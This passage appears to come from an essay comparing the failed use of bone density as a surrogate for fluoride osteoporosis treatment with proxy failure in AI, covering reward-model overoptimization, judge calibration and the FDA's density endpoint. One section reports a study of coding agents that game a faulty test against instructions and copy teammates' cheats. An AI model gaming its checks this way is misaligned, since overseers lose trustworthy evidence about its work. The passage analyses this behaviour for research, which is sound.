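| Low against high doses of the same preparation | Added density protects poorly at every dose | Added density protects at low doses, and the benefit disappears at high ones |
| Low-dose fluoride against another drug with the same density gain | Different fracture rates | Similar fracture rates |
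| Bone samples at low doses | Abnormal mineralization wherever density rises | Normal bone below some threshold |

The best test would randomly assign women to placebo or one of several doses of a single preparation, then count fractures. Nobody has run a large enough trial of this kind to settle the question. The low-dose trials that reported fewer vertebral fractures lend some support to the extremal reading, but they changed the preparation as well as the dose. The later slow-release trial found fewer vertebral fractures without a significant difference in density. If that result is right, fluoride may have helped the spine by some route other than density, which would favour the causal reading. But the trial had only 85 women and could easily have missed a modest difference in density.

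The causal reading has better support, because Lundy's biopsies showed directly that fluoride delayed mineralization while bone density rose. An excessive dose could still have made the damage much worse, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that the forms of Goodhart's law often occur together.

### What happens to features the proxy omits

Spine scans give little information about how strong a leg bone is. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when an optimizer pursues a proxy that covers only some of the things people value. In their model, these things are attributes of the world. People always prefer more of each attribute, but resources are limited, and every attribute has a lowest possible level.

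Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimizer settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy, and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so the state could not have been final.

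Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two features, x and y, neither of which can go below zero. The true value is x + y, and the limit on resources is:

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The best possible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a value of 6.64. If the optimizer maximizes x alone, it ends with y at 0 and x at about 4.25, the largest x for which 2^x + 1 ≤ 20. The value of a world that began at (3, 3) therefore falls from 6 to about 4.25.

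The table follows one possible path from (3, 3), on which y stays at 3 until the limit forces it down.

| x (the proxy) | y (omitted) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

At first x grows without reducing y, and the true value rises with it. In the last step x rises by less than 0.1, while the true value falls by more than 0.9.

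If the world starts out worse, at (2, 2), the same optimizer raises its value slightly, from 4 to 4.25. Neth uses this case against a second theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, according to which the harm from optimizing an incomplete proxy eventually exceeds any limit. That holds only if some omitted attribute can fall far enough, and here no attribute can fall below zero. The theorem's conditions also exclude any scale of value that has a worst possible level, and Neth considers that restriction implausible.

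Neth proposes a different condition. Optimization will leave people worse off than they started if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. The start at (3, 3) meets this condition, but the start at (2, 2) does not.

For fluoride, x would be bone density in the spine and y would be the strength of cortical bone. The condition plausibly holds, since no gain in the spine would make up for limbs with no strength. Density also rose in the spine while it fell in the forearm. But the resemblance is loose in three ways.

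Bone density is what Neth calls a correlated proxy, one that people use because it tends to accompany what they want. Patients do not value it for its own sake, whereas x in Neth's example is part of the true value. Neth shows that the result about omitted features still holds for correlated proxies.

A more serious difficulty is that the model's fixed budget forces trade-offs that bone does not seem to face in general. Odanacatib raised density and reduced fractures of both the spine and the hip. There is also little sign that fluoride moved mineral from the limbs to the spine. Lundy's group thought calcium might have run short, which would be a kind of budget, but could not establish it. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that the model leaves no room for efficiency gains, because every improvement makes something else worse. That is too strong, since a world at (3,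 3) has some slack.

The theorem also describes the end state of optimization, but nobody pushed bone density to its maximum. The model shows how a feature can get worse when it is left out of the measure being optimized, but fluoride probably did its damage in another way.

### Reward models and the peak in true reward

The AI result most similar to the pattern in the table above comes from Gao and colleagues. Developers often train a language model on human preferences. They first build a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement, and checking it against people at every stage is expensive.

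Gao and colleagues avoided that expense by replacing the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model and whose scores they defined as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

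They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it produces answers the proxy scores highly. To measure how far either method had moved the outputs from the original model's, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, in units called nats. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

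- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β the effect that eventually reverses it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at about 37 percent of the distance at which it returns to zero. The proxy score generally kept rising after the peak, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have seen no reason to stop.

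Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they were less prone to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality.

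Gao and colleagues classified their result using the four forms of Goodhart's law. They attributed part of the gap between proxy and gold scores to regressional noise, but thought the downturn in gold scores was mainly extremal. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then overrate absurdly long ones. They expected no adversarial effects because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. So the AI experiment that most resembles the fluoride trial probably shows a different form of Goodhart's law than the trial does. The trial also compared only two conditions, so it cannot show whether bone strength would have peaked at a lower dose.

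Newer work connects the safe amount of optimization to the evidence behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and varied the number of human-style comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. Their theory says that the achievable gain grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization brings no benefit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Squaring the number of comparisons doubles log M and raises this limit by only about 40 percent. The formula fitted the experiments well, although plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxies.

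Medicine has no equivalent formula, but physicians who judged fluoride by bone density also relied on a proxy beyond the evidence for it.

### Agents that learn to cheat

Nothing in the fluoride case corresponds to an agent that finds a flaw in its own test. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this behavior, with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. The agents received programming problems in which one faulty test rejected correct code. They could report the fault or submit honest code that failed the test, but the instructions forbade writing code merely to pass it.

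When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Ninety-four percent of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

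Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only one cheat in 172, yet 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, even though that cheat was nearly always marked as rejected. Vaid suggests that acceptance works as a kind of permission, and that agents can also find in the record a method that passes the test. The second explanation would account for agents copying even rejected cheats.

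Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain this.

### How far the comparison holds

In both the fluoride case and these AI systems, the proxy tracked the goal in the data that people first collected, but someone then intervened in a way those data did not cover. The proxy, whether a density scan, a reward score or a passed test, did not show the resulting harm. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with AI judges, which can agree with experts on typical outputs but overrate a few rare ones that training then makes common.

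The fluoride case and AI differ greatly in the amount of search. Choosing the best of n options corresponds to a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. If physicians had picked fluoride as the best of four candidate drugs, that would be about 0.6 nats, compared with 10 nats for the best of 60,000 answers. The comparison is rough, because physicians also had biological reasons for choosing fluoride. But it suggests that a proxy can fail badly without much optimization if the chosen intervention affects the goal in a way the proxy doesn't measure. With AI, a long search may also find rare failures that a short one would have missed.

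Unlike an AI system, bone also cannot learn. Fluoride affected each woman's skeleton through chemistry, and damage in one woman did not make damage in another more likely. An AI system can discover a weakness in its test, exploit it again and pass the method on to other systems. A safeguard that works against a drug's harms may therefore fail against a capable AI agent.

The medical case is also easier because researchers can count fractures. Doctors may disagree about whether a crack is a fracture, but the Mayo Clinic team could compare the scans with broken bones. AI developers often cannot observe what they want as directly. The gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiment was itself a model's output, and they acknowledge a further gap between what human labellers mark as good and what they actually want. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though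 it was grasping a ball.

"Specification gaming" is therefore a poor name for the fluoride case. Gao and colleagues count reward-model overoptimization as a special case of it, which is reasonable because an optimization process there searches for whatever raises the score. In the fluoride case, people chose both the measure and the drug, and nothing was searching for a loophole. Density rose as intended, but the treatment failed to serve its purpose. "Proxy failure" is a better general term, which Neth borrows from earlier work and uses whenever maximizing a proxy leads to bad outcomes. "Surrogate paradox" is more exact for the limb fractures.

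Some AI papers cite the medical literature on surrogate endpoints, but no work on AI alignment appears to base an argument on the fluoride trial.

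## Validating a proxy: bone density since 1990 and evaluations of AI systems

After the fluoride trial, regulators lost confidence in bone density as a substitute for fractures, and companies had to count fractures to win approval for a new drug. According to IFP, such a trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 participants and costs more than $500 million. In 2013 a group of academics founded SABRE, the Study to Advance Bone Mineral Density as a Regulatory Endpoint, to find out whether trials could measure gains in density instead. They needed no new patients because almost every osteoporosis trial had already measured density, but the data were scattered among companies and research groups and took years to collect.

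### What the pooled trials show

Vilaca, Schini and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD*, analysed SABRE's data from 22 placebo-controlled trials with 122,235 participants. For each trial, they calculated how much more bone density changed on the drug than on placebo at the total hip, a scan region that covers the femoral neck, the trochanter and the bone just below them. They also calculated how much the drug changed the risk of fracture, then fitted a line across the trials to measure trial-level surrogacy. The fit was best with density at 24 months, which 14 or 15 of the trials had measured, depending on the type of fracture.

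| Fracture type | Trials | Women with fractures | R² (95% interval) | Surrogate threshold effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertebral | 14 | 4,402 | 0.73 (0.33–0.84) | 1.43% |
| Hip | 14 | 837 | 0.41 (0.02–0.65) | 3.07% |
| Nonvertebral | 15 | 6,440 | 0.53 (0.11–0.72) | 2.13% |
| All fractures with symptoms | 15 | 7,353 | 0.71 (0.32–0.83) | 2.04% |

The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest gain in density over placebo that reliably predicts fewer fractures. The SABRE team drew a band around the fitted line, wide enough that it should contain 95 percent of new trials. The threshold is the gain at which the whole band falls below a risk ratio of 1. A drug that raised total hip density by 2.5 percent more than placebo would exceed the threshold for vertebral and nonvertebral fractures but not for hip fractures.

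Vilaca and colleagues cite an R² above 0.65 as a reasonable target for a surrogate. Bone density meets that target for vertebral fractures but not for nonvertebral fractures, the kind that fluoride increased.

SABRE also estimated how much of the drugs' benefit density accounts for. The project's sponsor, the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH), reported preliminary results to regulators in its *Legacy Biomarker Qualification Project Status Update 1* (2016). The change in total hip density explained 62 percent of the drugs' effect on vertebral fractures, 65 percent of their effect on hip fractures and 67 percent of their effect on nonvertebral fractures. Prentice's criteria require a proxy to capture the full effect, and density does not seem to do that even among drugs that work. Spinal density, which fluoride raised most, explained only 28 percent of the effect on vertebral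 fractures.

Seventeen of the 22 trials tested antiresorptive drugs, which slow the breakdown of bone. Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, asked whether the results also hold for drugs that work differently. Teriparatide, which builds bone, and odanacatib were the only such drugs with 24-month data. Both trials fell on the fitted line. Without them, R² rose from 0.73 to 0.78 for vertebral fractures and fell from 0.71 to 0.65 for all fractures with symptoms. They also added three trials in which women took a bone-building drug and then an antiresorptive, and found a similar relationship.

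The paper concludes that density predicts fracture benefit "regardless of drug mechanism", which is a lot to infer from two trials. Using density at 12 months raised the number of trials of other drugs to five, but density predicts fractures less well then. The thresholds are also imprecise. For antiresorptive drugs alone, *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials* gives a threshold of 2.07 percent for fractures with symptoms, with an interval from 1.70 to 5.77.

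A threshold estimated from trials with thousands of women might not work in a trial with hundreds. Dufault, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Monte Carlo Resampling Validates Use of Bone Mineral Density Change as Surrogate* by drawing simulated trials of 100 to 1,000 women from the existing data, 1,000 times for each original trial. The results generally became stable at about 500 women. Above that size, at least 90 percent of the simulated trials agreed with the original result for vertebral fractures in nine of 11 trials, and for hip fractures and all fractures with symptoms in every trial. This shows that smaller trials can measure density precisely enough, but not that the threshold works for a new kind of drug, because every simulated patient came from a trial of an old one.

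### The regulator's decision and the missing trial

On 19 December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) qualified the percent change in total hip bone density two years after a patient's first scan as a validated surrogate endpoint. The scans must use dual-energy X-ray absorptiometry (DXA), the standard method. Companies may use this measure instead of fractures in phase 3 trials, the large trials that normally precede approval, in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. The decision covers "investigational therapies" in general, and the FDA's announcement does not specify a class of drug or a minimum gain.

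The FDA qualifies a measure only for a stated context of use, which it describes as the boundaries within which the data justify relying on the measure. For bone density, those boundaries specify the patients, the scan and the timing, but not how the drug works. Sutter (2026), in *Osteoporosis Drug Development Boosted By New Bone Mineral Density Surrogate Endpoint*, reports that the change in density can support regular approval. FNIH had more cautiously proposed accelerated approval, followed by studies to confirm the benefit.

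Susan Ott objected to the new policy in a 2026 Viewpoint in *JAMA*. According to RheumNow's *A Better Approach to Preventing Osteoporotic Fractures* (2026), she points out that the pooled analysis left out the fluoride trial, in which the drug raised spinal density more than any other drug tested so far but increased fractures. Strontium is also absent from FNIH's list of the drugs in the database.

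The omission matters because SABRE set out to collect data from all randomized, placebo-controlled trials of osteoporosis drugs with fracture outcomes, and the Mayo Clinic trial was one. R² depends on squared distances from the fitted line, so including a trial in which density rose and fractures tripled could lower it considerably, even though that trial recorded only 96 nonvertebral fractures and the pooled data contain thousands.

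There may have been a practical obstacle. Women who completed four years of treatment before March 1990 had their first scans by early 1986, before DXA entered clinical use in 1987. Riggs and colleagues also reported density at the femoral neck and trochanter, not the total hip.

IFP defends the use of bone density on scientific grounds. It calls fluoride "mechanistically exceptional" because fluoride changes the chemistry of bone directly, whereas modern drugs act on the cells that build and remove bone. IFP adds that a drug like fluoride would not reach human trials today, because developers must first show in animals that denser bone is also stronger.

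This defence is only partly convincing. Fluoride also stimulated the cells that build bone, so a reviewer in 1990 could reasonably have classed it with the bone-building drugs. Animal tests might not have ruled it out either, since moderate amounts of fluoride strengthened bone in one rat study.

### Would fluoride have passed the threshold?

Fluoride increased bone density by 12 percent in the femoral neck and 10 percent in the trochanter over four years. If these gains were steady, they were about 6 and 5 percent after two years. This is plausible because in Cochrane's pooled results, the gain in the spine was almost exactly twice as large at four years as at two.

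The total hip also includes the bone below the trochanter, which makes up roughly half of the scanned area. The Mayo Clinic team did not report this bone separately, so the table shows what would follow from three assumptions about it. In the last row, it loses density as fast as the shaft of the forearm did.

| Assumed two-year change in the rest of the hip | Estimated gain in total hip | Vertebral threshold (1.43%) | Nonvertebral threshold (2.13%) | Hip threshold (3.07%) |
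|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5.5% | 5.5% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 0% | 2.8% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| −2% | 1.8% | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Fluoride passes the vertebral threshold in every row, although it did not detectably reduce vertebral fractures. It passes the nonvertebral threshold unless the rest of the hip lost bone. These are rough estimates from older scanners, but they suggest that a rule based on density alone would probably have approved fluoride for preventing at least one kind of fracture.

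Sodium fluoride would have failed under FNIH's own proposal, which also required a company to show normal or improved bone quality in animals and fewer vertebral fractures in a randomized human trial. Fluoride did not meet the fracture requirement in the Mayo Clinic trial. Bone samples from patients would also have revealed a problem, as Lundy's biopsies did. The FDA's 2025 announcement mentions neither vertebral fractures nor bone samples, which the agency has required from makers of osteoporosis drugs.

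Ott also objects that two years is too short. According to RheumNow's summary, the spongy bone inside the skeleton takes about five years to renew itself, and cortical bone takes about twice as long. Drugs that suppress this renewal may let microscopic damage build up, which probably causes the unusual thigh-bone fractures some patients suffer after long treatment. Odanacatib's excess of strokes also emerged only after two years.

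The fluoride trials support this objection. In Cochrane's pooled results, the excess of nonvertebral fractures was clear after four years but not after two, so a two-year trial could have missed most of the harm even if it had recorded every fracture.

Small trials can also miss rare harms. Suppose a drug causes one extra serious injury per thousand women a year. A trial that gives it to 250 women for two years would see an average of 0.5 extra injuries, with about a 61 percent chance of seeing none. FNIH acknowledged this risk and suggested larger and longer safety studies, possibly after approval.

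### Calibrating an AI judge

AI developers face the same choice between a cheap measure and an expensive one. They often use a language model, called a judge, to grade the answers of other AI systems, because human experts cost far more. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, treat the judge's score as a surrogate endpoint and propose a way to check it.

They first collect trusted labels for a small share of one system's answers. With these they fit a curve that converts the judge's score into the label it predicts, on the condition that a higher score never predicts a worse label. The curve can also take account of an answer's length, since judges tend to favour long answers. For each new system, they then collect a few more trusted labels and test whether:

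average of (trusted label − predicted label) = 0

If the average is close to zero, they keep using the curve for that system. Otherwise they fit a new curve or decline to report an absolute score.

Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with answers from five systems. The curve they fitted on a base system also worked for a near copy of that system, a more expensive model and a version with different instructions. It failed for a system they had deliberately made unhelpful. The calibrated judge overrated that system's answers by 0.31 on average, and the audit flagged the system.

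The method ranked pairs of systems correctly 99 percent of the time with trusted labels for 5 percent of answers, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling every answer. Confidence intervals computed from the raw judge scores did not contain the true value in any of the 50 runs.

The audit is like counting fractures in a small sample of patients on each new drug, instead of assuming that bone density means the same thing for every drug. This would have been the right precaution with fluoride. But the trusted labels in the experiment came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that a cheap judge can approximate a more expensive model, not that either model's scores match what people want. The audit also checks only an average, so a system could pass even if the judge underrates it on easy questions and overrates it on dangerous ones.

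### From better scores to better results

A judge can grade individual answers accurately and still be a poor guide to which changes will help users. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, studies this problem for companies that want to release a change without an A/B test, which randomly gives users either the old or the new version. Schultzberg treats each past change as a clinical trial and asks for trial-level surrogacy, which means that a change's effect on the evaluation score predicts its effect on users.

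He proves that this neither implies nor follows from unit-level surrogacy, which Prentice defined as a treatment affecting the outcome only through the surrogate. Suppose every change affects users only through the score, but a higher score pleases users after half of the changes and annoys them after the other half. Prentice's condition then holds within each change, yet a rise in the score can't be used to predict whether the next change will help. Now suppose every change raises the score and users' satisfaction by the same amount, but through separate routes. The score then predicts the benefit perfectly, although Prentice's condition fails.

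To measure trial-level surrogacy, a company compares the two effects across its past changes. Random error in either effect makes the relationship look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's example, the true R² is 0.6. The true effects on the score have a variance of 4 and the measurement error adds 1, so 4/5, or 0.8, of the observed variation is real. For users, the true variance and the error variance are both 0.09, so half is real. The company would therefore observe:

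0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known error variances. In simulations with 200 past changes, the correction removed most of the bias. The same problem may explain part of SABRE's low R² for hip fractures, since the 837 women with hip fractures were spread over 14 trials, which makes the estimate for each drug imprecise.

The corrected figures give a threshold like SABRE's. In the example, a company that accepts a 10 percent risk of releasing a change that does not help can skip the A/B test if the score rises by at least 2.94 percentage points. It can drop the change if the score falls by at least 3.02 points. Changes in between, about 80 percent of the total, would still need an A/B test.

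Schultzberg also applied the method to 183 real headline changes from Upworthy, a news site that tested different headlines on its readers. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the click rate. The corrected R² was only 0.023, and measurement error was too small to explain the weak relationship. To be approved, a change had to raise the rating by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so the method approved none and sent all 183 to an A/B test. People don't necessarily click on clear headlines, so the result is little guide to better-matched evaluations, but it shows that the method can reject a poor proxy.

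More data cannot correct the bias of a judge that treats the old and new versions differently. In another of Schultzberg's examples, a change truly improves answers by 2 percentage points, but the judge is 3 points less likely to recognize a good answer in the new version's style. The judge's ordinary errors shrink the gain to 1.7 points, and the bias subtracts 1.95, so the measured effect is a loss of 0.25 points. Strontium similarly biased bone scans, but in the drug's favour.

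Combining different kinds of change can also make a useless proxy look good. Schultzberg constructs a case with two classes of change in which R² is zero within each class but 0.81 when they are pooled, because one class has higher average effects on both the score and the users. This is less of a concern for SABRE's results, because R² stayed high among antiresorptive drugs alone. But that group includes several kinds of drug, and most kinds had too few trials to analyse separately.

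Once a company starts releasing changes based on their scores alone, it no longer learns how those changes affect users. The scores could stop predicting the effects of released changes entirely while the remaining A/B tests looked normal. Schultzberg proves that, without further data, any failure rate from 0 to 100 percent among released changes is compatible with the company's data. He proposes random audits, in which the company runs A/B tests on a randomly chosen share of the changes it would otherwise have released without one.

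The FDA's decision creates the same blind spot. If companies stop running fracture trials because density is enough for approval, there will be little new evidence on whether density still predicts fractures. The FDA could do the equivalent of a random audit by requiring fracture trials for a random selection of the drugs that pass on density.

### New kinds of system and unsafe outcomes

Schultzberg's method assumes that the next change comes from the same population as the past ones, which he calls the strongest assumption in the paper. A company can defend this assumption when it makes another small edit to a prompt after many similar ones. It has much less reason to rely on the assumption for a new training method or a much more capable model, just as data on antiresorptive drugs did not show that fluoride would fail to prevent fractures. Someone also has to decide which changes belong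 to the same class before seeing their results.

Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) describe a similar limit in medicine in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*. They consider using an AI model's predictions as a surrogate for patients' outcomes, for example by predicting heart failure from recordings of the heart's electrical activity before and after treatment. This works only if the treatment's effect on heart failure shows up in the recordings. They say this assumption can't be tested unless someone has observed treated patients' outcomes, however accurate the model is on untreated patients. With a small number of observed outcomes, they can correct the estimate of the treatment's effect.

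Landesberg and Narayan's audit can work better for a new kind of system because it collects fresh labels for each one. But it needs reliable labels, which are harder to get when a system's work is too complex for people to check.

Some outcomes are also too harmful to observe on purpose. Vilaca and colleagues note that researchers already hesitate to give placebos to women at high risk of fracture. A company testing headlines loses some clicks when an audit fails, but no company can run an A/B test to find out how often an AI system helps someone cause mass casualties. Rare failures would be hard to rule out even if testing were safe. To show with 95 percent confidence that a failure occurs less than once in 100,000 uses, a developer would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure.
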